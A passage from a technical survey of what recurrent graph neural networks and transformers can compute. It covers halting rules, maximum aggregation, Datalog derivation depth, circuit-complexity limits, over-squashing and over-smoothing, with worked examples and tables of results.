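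The restriction on halting networks is necessary because a halting signal can carry information between unconnected parts of a graph. Suppose every node records whether the round number is even, and the network outputs that bit when it halts. Adding a separate path on which a mark is still spreading delays the halt, which can change the answer at a node that never received a message from the path. This example contradicts Bollen and colleagues' claim that all halting networks respect colour refinement at single nodes.

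### Maximum aggregation without a halting signal

Bonet examines networks that have neither a halting signal nor the ability to count. They aggregate with a function such as the maximum, which depends only on the set of neighbouring states and not on how often each occurs. The main theorem applies to networks with these properties:

- The states converge on every finite graph.
- A node's final state depends only on its initial features and on the set of its neighbours' final states.
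- Only finitely many final states can occur.
- A simplified replay ends in the same final states as the network. In the replay, each node starts in the final state it would have without neighbours. In each round, it moves to the final state that fits its neighbours' current ones.
- There is an order on the final states such that nodes only move upwards during the replay, and higher neighbours never lead to a lower state.

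One of Bonet's examples is the network mentioned earlier whose isolated nodes approach 1/3 without reaching it. It has black and red nodes and the update

$$h_v \leftarrow \mathrm{clip}\Big(-\tfrac12 h_v + 2\max_{v \to u} h_u + c_v\Big),$$

where clip limits values to the range from 0 to 1, and $c_v$ is ½ for black nodes and 1 for red ones. Only four final states occur. A black node without outgoing edges ends at 1/3 and a red one at 2/3. A black node whose outgoing edges all lead to black dead ends satisfies h = −h/2 + 2/3 + 1/2 and so ends at 7/9. Every other node ends at 1. Despite its infinite run, the network only answers a question about nodes at most two steps away.

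Networks with all five properties compute exactly the Boolean combinations of reachability and safety. These are the formulas built with "and", "or" and "not" from least fixpoints that use only ◇ and greatest fixpoints that use only □. Bonet gives translations in both directions. When a formula is translated into a network, each part of the formula becomes a feature with value 0 or 1. The network computes "and" as clip(x + y − 1), "or" as clip(x + y), "not" as 1 − x, and ◇ as the maximum over neighbours. A feature for a recursive variable never falls once it has reached 1. For example, "a red node is reachable and no green node is" needs only two features, one for each colour. Its negation is allowed because no recursion builds on it.

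### The long path and the self-loop

Bonet also proves that networks with the first four properties cannot compute whether an infinite path starts at a node, written νY.◇Y. On a finite graph, such a path exists exactly when the node can reach a directed cycle.

Suppose all nodes have the same features. Let $t_0$ be the final state of a node without outgoing edges, and let $t_{i+1}$ be the final state of a node whose only neighbour is in state $t_i$. Compare a path $u_3 \to u_2 \to u_1 \to u_0$ with a single node that has an edge to itself.

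| Round | $u_0$ | $u_1$ | $u_2$ | $u_3$ | Self-loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $t_0$ | $t_0$ | $t_0$ | $t_0$ | $t_0$ |
| 1 | $t_0$ | $t_1$ | $t_1$ | $t_1$ | $t_1$ |
| 2 | $t_0$ | $t_1$ | $t_2$ | $t_2$ | $t_2$ |
| 3 | $t_0$ | $t_1$ | $t_2$ | $t_3$ | $t_3$ |

The first node of a path with $k$ edges ends in state $t_k$, while a node with a self-loop goes through $t_0, t_1, t_2, \ldots$. Because the self-loop node must converge and has only finitely many possible states, it stays at $t_K$ from some step $K$ on. The first node of a path with $K$ edges also ends at $t_K$, so every readout gives both nodes the same answer, even though an infinite path starts only at the self-loop node. By the same argument, the network cannot compute "some path stays among p-nodes forever" or "a node where such a path starts is reachable".

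This argument depends on the assumption about the replay, because a simple converging network does compute νY.◇Y. The network starts every node at 1 and repeatedly sets each node to the maximum value among its successors, or to 0 if it has none. On a path with k edges, the first node falls to 0 in round k + 1, while the self-loop stays at 1. The removal of marks in the example from Pflueger and colleagues works the same way. The theorem does not apply to this network because a node without neighbours ends at 0, so the replay starts the self-loop at 0 and leaves it there. The theorem therefore shows only that converging maximum networks with a faithful replay cannot detect infinite paths.

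Starting at 1 does not help in the same way with nested fixpoints. "A node where an infinite path starts is reachable" happens to be equivalent to "an infinite path starts here", but in general the outer recursion may use a 1 that the inner recursion later changes to 0. A cycle can then preserve that 1, as with the false warnings at d and e. Bonet lists two known ways to obtain the missing sign of completion: a halting signal from outside, as in Bollen and colleagues, or counters inside the network, as in Bollen and Vansummeren. Such counters take more values as graphs grow, so a network with finitely many final states cannot use them.

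It is not known whether the limit also holds on undirected graphs. The argument does not carry over, because a path can go back and forth along an edge forever, so an infinite path starts at every node with a neighbour.

### Everything that colour refinement allows

If the nodes receive the graph size n, the remaining limits almost disappear. Rosenbluth and Grohe prove that a recurrent GNN with one layer, sum aggregation, a ReLU network as its update and rational parameters can compute every computable node function that respects colour refinement, meaning that the function gives the same value to any two nodes with the same colours in graphs of equal size. Each node receives n, its own features and the length k of the longest feature in the graph. Each node also has its own "finished" signal, and its answer counts from the round in which that signal turns on.

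In outline, each node first computes its colour after 2n rounds of refinement. Written in full, this colour can be exponentially long, so the proof uses a compact form that stores repeated parts only once. From this form, the node computes a graph containing a node of the same colour. This graph may differ from the original. For example, if the original consists of two separate triangles, the computed graph might be a ring of six nodes. The node then runs the desired algorithm on the computed graph, and the answer is also correct for the original because the function respects colour refinement.

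The update runs arbitrary algorithms by simulating a Turing machine, one step per round. The simulation stores bits as base-4 digits that are always 1 or 3, but adding two messages can produce a 2, which has no meaning in that format. The network therefore converts messages to ordinary binary fractions before adding them, then converts the sum back. Another part of the network keeps the nodes synchronised, because some finish a simulated step of the algorithm earlier than others.

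The overhead is polynomial, but the bound implied by the proof is on the order of $n^{10}k^2$. For 100 nodes, $n^{10}$ is $10^{20}$. Rosenbluth and Grohe leave open whether a construction with less overhead exists.

They also show that the network needs the graph size as an input to reach this full generality, unless it can sum the states of all nodes in each round and so compute the size itself. Even with unlimited computation, the network cannot distinguish what colour refinement cannot, so the satisfiability formulas A and B still receive the same answer. If the nodes start with random numbers, which almost surely distinguish them, the network can compute any computable function of nodes on connected graphs. Each run succeeds with probability above one half and otherwise returns no answer, so repeated runs make success as likely as desired.

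| Result | Stopping rule | Aggregation and update | Receives graph size | Can compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pflueger and colleagues | stable output | any functions | no | everything that respects colour refinement across graphs of all sizes |
| Ahvonen and colleagues, floats | accepting state | sum, truncated ReLU | no | exactly a logic of repeated graded modal rules |
| Bollen and colleagues | halting signal at every node | sum, ReLU | no | at least the graded μ-calculus |
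| Bollen and Vansummeren | stable state, undirected graphs | sum, ReLU | no | at least the graded μ-calculus |
| Bonet | states converge, with a faithful replay | maximum | no | exactly the Boolean combinations of reachability and safety |
| Rosenbluth and Grohe | "finished" signal at each node | sum, ReLU | yes | every computable function that respects colour refinement |

### Weights that exist and weights that training finds

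Grohe's lecture slides, *Logic and the Power of Recurrent Graph Neural Networks*, divide the theory of GNNs into three questions: which functions a network can compute, how well it generalises, and how to find good parameters efficiently. All the theorems above concern the first. The impossibility results also apply to trained networks, because training cannot find parameters that do not exist. The positive results show only that suitable parameters exist, and their authors constructed these parameters by hand.

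Gradient descent is unlikely to produce a network with synchronised counters or a simulated Turing machine, since it does not always find a reliable update even for breadth-first search. Halting adds another function to learn, and the tests on larger chessboards showed that a trained halting score can be unreliable.

Rosenbluth and Grohe's construction also needs states whose length grows with the graph, but ordinary hardware uses numbers of fixed length. Their result therefore does not apply directly to a network in 32-bit arithmetic. The floating-point results of Ahvonen and colleagues come closer to that case.

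Bonet's approach is the easiest to apply after training, because some of its sufficient conditions can be checked by inspecting the weights. For maximum networks, the conditions of the monotone regime, such as non-negative weights, also make the replay faithful. But Bonet relies on whole-number weights and clipped activations to guarantee finitely many final states, and trained weights are rarely whole numbers. Tests of the two translations on 13 properties found no discrepancy in 9,960 checks, but the networks in those tests were built from formulas, and Bonet has not yet applied the method to a trained network.

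## How many rounds an inference needs, and what a fixed depth cannot do

A network with a halting rule can run for as many rounds as an inference needs, and that number depends on the proofs of the fact being inferred. *The Complexity of Why-Provenance for Datalog Queries* (Calautti, Livshits and colleagues, 2023) defines a proof tree as a tree with the proved fact at its root and given facts at its leaves, in which each fact above the leaves follows from its children by one rule. The height of the tree is the number of rule applications on its longest branch. The *derivation height* of a fact is the smallest height among its proof trees.

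As on the five-node path, forward chaining first derives a fact in exactly the round that equals the height of its shallowest derivation tree. If that height is k + 1, the facts just below the root have trees of height at most k. By induction, they are all present after round k, so round k + 1 can apply the last rule. The fact cannot appear earlier, because a fact that first appears in round j has a tree of height j.

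The running example of Calautti and colleagues has two rules:

*S(x) gives A(x).*

*A(y), A(z) and T(y,z,x) give A(x).*

The given facts are S(a), T(a,a,b), T(a,a,c), T(a,a,d) and T(b,c,a). One proof of A(d) derives A(a) from S(a) and then uses A(a) twice, so it has height 2. Another derives A(b) and A(c) from A(a), uses them to derive A(a) again, and then derives A(d), so it has height 4. Repeating these steps produces taller and taller proofs, but A(d) still appears in round 2.

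Recursion does not always require many rounds. Fan, Koutris and Roy (2025), in *Circuits and Formulas for Datalog over Semirings*, call a program *bounded* if it reaches its fixpoint in a constant number of rounds, whatever the size of the input. Here is a small example:

*Triggered(x) gives Alert(x).*

*Guard(x) and Alert(y) give Alert(x).*

Round 1 alerts the triggered sensors, round 2 alerts all the guards, and round 3 adds nothing, even with a million objects. A message-passing network may still fail on this program, because the second rule does not require an edge between the guard and the sensor.

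### One hop per round

After L rounds of message passing, the state of a node v depends only on its L-hop neighbourhood, which consists of all nodes with a path of at most L edges to v, their features, and the edges on those paths. The proof is by induction. Before the first round, a node's state depends only on its own features. Round t + 1 computes the state of v from the states that v and its neighbours had after round t. Each of those states depends only on its own node's t-hop neighbourhood, which lies within the (t + 1)-hop neighbourhood of v.

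No fixed L is therefore enough for reachability. L rounds fail on a path of L + 1 edges, as two layers did on the five-node path, because the last node's L-hop neighbourhood is the same whether or not the first node is marked. This holds for any message, aggregation and update functions. It also holds if every node has a unique number as a feature, even though such numbers would remove the limits of colour refinement.

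Longer rules do not reduce the number of message-passing rounds. The rule "Reached(x), Edge(x,y) and Edge(y,z) give Reached(z)" halves the derivation height on a long path, but each application spans two edges and so needs two rounds.

Numerical tasks can be more forgiving. Wang and colleagues define the *effective dependency radius* as the smallest number of hops from which a node's target value can be predicted to a chosen accuracy. In one of their examples, every node of a ring repeatedly applies

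$$h \leftarrow \alpha P h + (1-\alpha)X,$$

where P averages the two neighbours and X holds independent inputs of variance 1. Stopping after k rounds causes a mean squared error of at most $\alpha^{2k}$. For α = 0.5, five rounds bring the error below 0.001, even if the task prescribes fifty. Reachability allows no such approximation, since a single mark fifty edges away changes the answer from no to yes.

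### Joining paths instead of extending them

The number of rounds also depends on how the rules are written. On a path of 64 edges with a mark at the start, the Reached rule takes 64 rounds. The following program works with pairs of nodes instead:

*Edge(x,y) gives Path(x,y).*

*Path(x,y) and Path(y,z) give Path(x,z).*

Each application of the second rule can join the longest paths found so far, so their length doubles.

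| Round | Longest path when extending by one edge | Longest path when joining two paths |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 |
| 4 | 4 | 8 |
| 5 | 5 | 16 |
| 6 | 6 | 32 |
| 7 | 7 | 64 |
| 64 | 64 | 64 |

The joining program takes seven rounds instead of 64, but it needs more storage and does more work per round. It ends up with 65 · 64/2 = 2,080 Path facts, whereas the Reached rule needs only one flag for each of the 65 nodes. Once all the Path facts are present, one application of the joining rule makes 43,680 derivations, one for every choice of a start, a middle and an end, compared with at most 64 for the Reached rule.

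Node flags alone cannot support this doubling. A Reached flag at node 32 records that the start leads there, but not where node 32 leads.

The same trick works for every *linear* program, meaning one whose rule bodies each contain at most one derived fact. A derivation in such a program is a chain of derived facts, so a fact follows exactly when such a chain reaches it. Joining chains takes a logarithmic number of rounds but requires storing pairs of derived facts. If each derived fact concerns a pair of objects, that means up to n⁴ entries for n objects.

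Fan and colleagues show that every linear program has circuits whose depth grows only with the square of the logarithm of the input size. Joining paths takes about log n rounds, and each round has to combine up to n possible middle nodes. Because each gate has two inputs, this combination takes about log n gates in a row, which gives the square. In message passing, each such combination counts as one aggregation. Fan and colleagues also cite a theorem by Karchmer and Wigderson that circuits made only of "and" and "or" cannot decide reachability at a depth smaller by more than a constant factor, so joining paths is about as fast as possible without negation.

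### Transformers with logarithmic depth

In a transformer, every position can read every other position in each layer, so distance in the graph no longer limits what a position can receive. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, use this to build path joining into a transformer that repeats the same two layers. If $B_\ell(i,j)$ states that a path of at most $2^\ell$ edges leads from i to j, the layers compute

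$$C_{\ell+1}(i,k,j) = B_\ell(i,k) \wedge B_\ell(k,j), \qquad B_{\ell+1}(i,j) = \exists k\; C_{\ell+1}(i,k,j).$$

The input has a position for each of the n² ordered pairs of nodes, and another n³ blank positions, called padding, hold the triples. The first layer looks up the two halves of each path, and the second checks whether any middle node connects the pair. After ⌈log₂ n⌉ repetitions of these two layers, the transformer can decide connectivity on any graph with n nodes, using the same weights for every n.

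A graph of 65 to 128 nodes takes 32 layers, including the 17 before the loop and the one after it. Merrill and Sabharwal add that 80 layers are enough for 2.1 billion nodes and describe such limits as practically unbounded. That is true only of depth, because the padding takes about 2.1 million positions for 128 nodes and would take about 10²⁸ for 2.1 billion.

The construction uses weights set by hand. To test whether trained networks also benefit from logarithmic depth, Merrill and Sabharwal used a different task, training networks to read a sequence of permutations of five elements and output their running product. For each network size, they took the best of several training runs and measured the sequence length up to which accuracy stayed at 95% or more. The fitted curve gives a length of about 23 for 6 layers and about 310 for 24. Doubling the length took about 4.8 more layers, close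 to the theoretical prediction. Increasing the width of a six-layer network from 128 to 1,024 raised the length only from about 9 to 30.

It is less clear whether this carries over to graphs. *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* (2025) argues that transformers learn an algorithm for connectivity only from the right training data. It also cites a study in which the task became harder for transformers to learn as the graphs grew.

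### Limits that remain without distance

The locality proof does not limit depth when every position can read all the others. Circuit complexity provides a different argument. TC⁰ is the class of problems that circuits of constant depth and polynomial size can solve, using "and", "or", "not" and majority gates with any number of inputs. Such circuits can add and compare numbers as a network layer does, provided each number has on the order of log n bits, so a fixed number of layers stays within TC⁰. Merrill and Sabharwal prove this for transformers, and show that wider states or more padding do not take them beyond TC⁰ as long as their size remains polynomial.

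Directed connectivity is complete for NL, the class of problems that a nondeterministic machine can solve with logarithmic memory. If a fixed-depth transformer of this kind could decide directed connectivity on all graphs, TC⁰ would equal NL. *Depth-Width tradeoffs in Algorithmic Reasoning of Graph Tasks with Transformers* (2025) states outright that such transformers cannot solve connectivity, but this result assumes that the two classes differ. The locality proof for plain message passing needs no such assumption.

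Some Datalog programs are harder still. *Foundations of Databases and Query Languages* (Krötzsch, 2015) states that answering Datalog queries is P-complete when the program is fixed and only the facts vary. Every problem solvable in polynomial time can therefore be translated into evaluating some fixed program. The two-rule program for A(x) shows how. A fact T(y,z,x) works like the propositional rule "y and z give x", and S(x) works like a starting fact. By changing the T facts, a user can make the same two rules run any propositional program whose rule bodies have two facts, and longer bodies can be split with auxiliary facts.

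Path joining does not apply to this program because the second rule uses two derived facts. A derivation branches at every step, so no single middle fact divides it into halves. In a chain of objects $c_0$ to $c_{20}$ with the facts S($c_0$) and T($c_i,c_i,c_{i+1}$), the proof tree of A($c_{20}$) uses S($c_0$) more than a million times, although forward chaining derives only 21 facts.

| Kind of program | Example | Rounds that suffice | What fewer rounds would imply |
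|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded | alerts | constant | – |
| Linear | reachability | logarithmic, with states for pairs | TC⁰ = NL, if a constant number sufficed |
| General | the two rules for A(x) | at most one per derivable fact | NC = P, if a power of the logarithm sufficed |

NC contains the problems that polynomial-size circuits can solve in a depth bounded by a power of log n. The classes form a chain, TC⁰ ⊆ NL ⊆ NC ⊆ P. Merrill and Sabharwal's impossibility results depend on the conjectures that TC⁰ ≠ NL and NC ≠ P, both unproved in 2025. The positive constructions do not depend on either conjecture. The limits are on solving a problem for inputs of every size, so a fixed network may still be correct on all the inputs that someone actually uses.

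### Trading depth for width

Even when all nodes are close together, the edges between them may carry too little information per round. Suppose two stars have 1,000 leaves each, and an edge joins their centres. Every leaf holds a number and has a partner in the other star, and the network must decide whether all partners hold equal numbers. No two nodes are more than three edges apart. But if each node's state consists of ten numbers, only ten can cross the central edge in each direction per round. In the worst case, an error-free comparison has to transmit as much information as one star's whole list, which takes about 50 rounds at 20 numbers per round.

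Loukas (2019) turned this kind of argument into a general method in *What graph neural networks cannot learn*. A message-passing network of width w sends at most about w log n bits along an edge per round, so lower bounds from distributed computing also apply to it. These bounds hold even if every node has a unique number and each layer can compute any function.

For depth d and n nodes, checking whether a given subgraph is connected requires, on some graphs,

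$$d\sqrt{w} = \Omega\!\left(\frac{\sqrt n}{\log n}\right).$$

Under this bound, quadrupling the width at best halves the required depth. The same bound applies to approximating the shortest path between two nodes within any constant factor, even on graphs where every pair of nodes is within about log n hops. Detecting a cycle of a fixed odd length, five or more, requires dw to grow almost in proportion to n.

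*Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth* (2024) contrasts the connectivity bound with the depth and width that transformers need, which are only logarithmic depth and a width that is a small power of the input size. The comparison favours transformers partly because it doesn't count connections. Full attention links all pairs of positions in every layer, while message passing uses only the given edges.

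Loukas also trained 240 networks to detect cycles of length four in graphs of 8 to 44 nodes. Small networks correctly classified every test graph of up to 16 nodes. On larger graphs no network exceeded 95% accuracy, and on the largest the best stayed below 80%. Those graphs had an average diameter of 11, and the deepest networks had 20 layers, so a lack of hops cannot explain the result. But as Loukas notes, such a test cannot confirm a lower bound, because training may have missed better weights. The bounds are also for the worst case and assume that no readout combines all nodes. With a sufficiently powerful readout, one round would be enough, since each node could pass on a list of its neighbours and the readout could find the cycles from those lists.

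### Over-squashing

In a tree where every node has two children, the root receives information from 1,024 nodes at distance ten, but its state has a fixed length. Researchers call the resulting loss of information *over-squashing*. Di Giovanni, Giusti and colleagues (2023), in *On Over-Squashing in Message Passing Neural Networks*, measure it by how much a small change in the features of node u can affect node v after m rounds:

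$$\left\lVert \frac{\partial h_v^{(m)}}{\partial h_u^{(0)}} \right\rVert \le (c\,\beta\,p)^m\,(S^m)_{vu}.$$

The first factor depends on the network, through the steepest slope c of its nonlinear function, its largest weight β and the length p of its states. The second depends on the graph. The matrix S contains the proportions in which each round mixes a node's own state with its neighbours' states.

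In a ring of 20 nodes where each node averages its two neighbours, two routes of ten edges lead to the opposite node. Each route halves the signal ten times, so after ten rounds averaging alone has scaled it by 2 · 2⁻¹⁰ = 1/512. Larger weights can make up for this, but they also amplify signals from nearby nodes. Influence faded in the original GNN too, because its contraction requirement limited the weights. Maximum aggregation can pass on a single mark at full strength, but it does not increase the capacity to carry different messages.

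Di Giovanni and colleagues tested this by having a network copy a label from one node to another, with as many layers as there were edges between them. Longer state vectors let the network copy labels across greater distances. The shape of the graph also mattered. At some distances, the same architecture with the same depth was perfect on one family of graphs and no better than chance on another, a difference that vanishing gradients from depth alone would not explain.

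Adding layers does not reliably help. If each layer multiplies gradients by at most 0.9, a gradient passed back through 50 layers shrinks to about 0.5% of its original size or less. Di Giovanni and colleagues prove a bound of this form and conclude that very deep networks tend to have vanishing gradients instead of over-squashing. They leave open whether an intermediate depth can avoid both.

Distance is also an incomplete measure of how hard it is to pass information between two nodes. Under simplifying assumptions about how the nonlinear units behave on average, the difficulty depends on *effective resistance*, the electrical resistance between the nodes if every edge were a wire of resistance 1. The effective resistance between the ends of a path of 64 edges is 64, and joining the ends with one extra edge reduces it to 64/65. Adding an edge to a graph never increases the effective resistance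 between any two nodes.

### Curvature of satisfiability graphs

Skenderi (2025), in *A Geometric Perspective on the Difficulties of Learning GNN-based SAT Solvers*, asks whether over-squashing explains why networks do poorly on dense formulas. The analysis uses a form of graph curvature, a number for each edge that is strongly negative when the edge is a bottleneck between two neighbourhoods with few other connections. For an edge between a literal in $d_i$ clauses and a clause with $d_j$ literals, it equals

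$$\frac{2}{d_i} + \frac{2}{d_j} - 2$$

if both numbers are at least 2 and the edge lies on no cycle of length four. A literal in ten clauses, one of which has three literals, gives −1.13. With four literals in that clause, the value falls to −1.3. Skenderi proves that in large random formulas with k literals per clause, the curvature approaches 2/k − 2 as the density grows. The limit is −1.33 for 3-SAT and −1.5 for 4-SAT.

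This fits the finding that networks fall further behind classical solvers on 4-SAT. To test the explanation, Skenderi trained two networks on ordinary formulas and then changed the edges of the test graphs to make them less negatively curved. The table gives the percentage of formulas solved. GCN is a simple graph convolutional network.

| Test formulas | NeuroSAT, original | NeuroSAT, rewired | GCN, original | GCN, rewired |
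|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3-SAT | 69.0 | 82.0 | 51.0 | 62.6 |
| 4-SAT | 43.6 | 68.6 | 18.0 | 37.4 |
| Mixed clause lengths | 73.4 | 90.2 | 47.0 | 69.6 |
| Community structure | 74.6 | 82.8 | 65.0 | 67.0 |

The gains are large, but the edges in these graphs encode the formula. Adding an edge puts another literal into a clause, which makes the clause easier to satisfy. Skenderi acknowledges that rewiring changes the constraints, so the networks may have done better simply because the new formulas were easier.

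A score based on curvature and density also had a correlation of 0.98 with NeuroSAT's error, compared with 0.32 for density alone. But the comparison covers only four collections of formulas, and most of the correlation comes from 4-SAT, which has by far the highest score and error. Among the other three, the collection with the lowest score has the highest error. Networks that received the curvature as an input did not improve consistently. The theorem about curvature is solid, but the evidence that curvature causes the failures is still weak.

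### Over-smoothing

A graph of three nodes is enough to show over-smoothing, the growing similarity of node states in deep networks. Nodes a, b and c are connected in a row, with edges in both directions, and each node repeatedly takes the average of its own value and its neighbours' values. If either a or c starts at 1 and the other two nodes start at 0, all three values approach 2/7. The difference between a and c halves in every round, so after ten rounds it is below 0.001, and which end started at 1 is hard for a readout to recover.

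*Towards Understanding and Avoiding Limitations of Convolutions on Graphs* treats over-smoothing as a special case of *rank collapse*, in which the states of all nodes depend almost entirely on a few independent patterns. It identifies two causes: a single round amplifies the same pattern in every feature, and over many rounds one pattern outgrows the rest. Using several types of edges, each with its own weights, can prevent the first. The second resembles a known problem of PageRank, an algorithm for ranking web pages, and the thesis adopts the PageRank remedy of mixing the original features back in every round. The ring example of Wang and colleagues uses the same kind of update. This update keeps nodes distinguishable for any number of rounds, but the influence of a node k hops away shrinks in proportion to $\alpha^k$, which again limits how far information travels.

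Nodes should sometimes end up in similar states. When the mark has spread along the whole five-node path, for example, every node correctly has the value 1. Over-smoothing is harmful only when it removes differences that the answer depends on.

### Three reasons why a distant fact has no effect

If a network's output doesn't reflect a distant fact, the network may have run too few rounds for that fact to reach the output node. In that case, changing the fact cannot change the output, whatever the weights, so wider states and more training data won't help. Comparing the number of rounds with the number of hops between the fact and the output node is enough to detect this.

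Even if the fact arrives, the state may be too compressed for the network to use it. Changing the fact then changes the output too little, or in the same way as changing some other fact would. In the two-star example, no weights can solve the task in ten rounds with ten numbers per state, but states of 1,000 numbers would remove the limit at the bridge.

Training may also fail to find suitable weights even when they exist, because an error in the last round has to be traced back through many earlier rounds to the step that caused it. Truncating gradients, as in the Sudoku experiments, makes this problem worse. The maximum update solves reachability over any distance with one bit per node, so if a trained network with enough rounds fails at 64 hops, the cause cannot be limited reach or storage.

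The last two cases are hard to tell apart in practice. Wider states greatly improved Chen's reachability network at ten hops, but a reachability mark needs only one bit, so the extra width may have made training easier rather than relieved compression. For satisfiability, nobody has written down good weights for a network like NeuroSAT to compare with the trained ones.

### What the remedies buy and cost

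Veličković argues that nearly all extensions of message passing amount to ordinary message passing on a modified graph. The table compares the remedies by how they modify the graph, assuming one with 1,000 nodes and 4,000 directed edges.

| Remedy | States | Messages or joins per round | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| More rounds | 1,000 | 4,000 | one more hop per round |
| Global node | 1,001 | 6,000 | any two nodes within two hops |
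| Edges between all nodes | 1,000 | about 1 million | any two nodes within one hop |
| States for all pairs | 1 million | about 1 billion | path length doubles per round |

Running more rounds adds no parameters, and each round still takes little computation. Where only a few edges connect two parts of a graph, however, extra rounds only give information more time to cross them. Errors can also accumulate over more rounds, and training has to backpropagate through a longer computation.

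A global node exchanges messages with every other node. It suits questions such as whether any sensor has been triggered, and it lets the alert program finish in a few rounds. But all long-distance messages share the global node's state. If that state holds ten numbers, collecting 1,000 arbitrary numbers still takes about 100 rounds. For reachability, the fact that a mark exists somewhere is not enough to determine whether a path leads to it from a given node.

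Shortcut edges spread the traffic over more routes. They need not join every pair of nodes, since certain sparse graphs keep the effective resistance low at any size with a fixed number of edges per node. But the network must be able to distinguish shortcuts from the original edges. If it treats a shortcut as an ordinary Edge fact, the Reached rule will derive false conclusions, much as rewiring a formula changes its clauses. A shortcut that stands for a real path avoids this, but finding that path is the task the network was meant to solve.

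Keeping a state for each pair of objects solves that problem by letting the network derive its own shortcuts. This suits questions about a few hundred objects where many pairs matter. On a large sparse graph with a single source, 64 rounds of updating single objects may well take less computation than seven rounds of updating pairs. For programs such as the two rules for A(x), no known arrangement of pairs or shortcuts reduces the number of rounds to a power of the logarithm of the input size on every input, so a network that must always be right has to be able to run for as many rounds as the derivation has levels.
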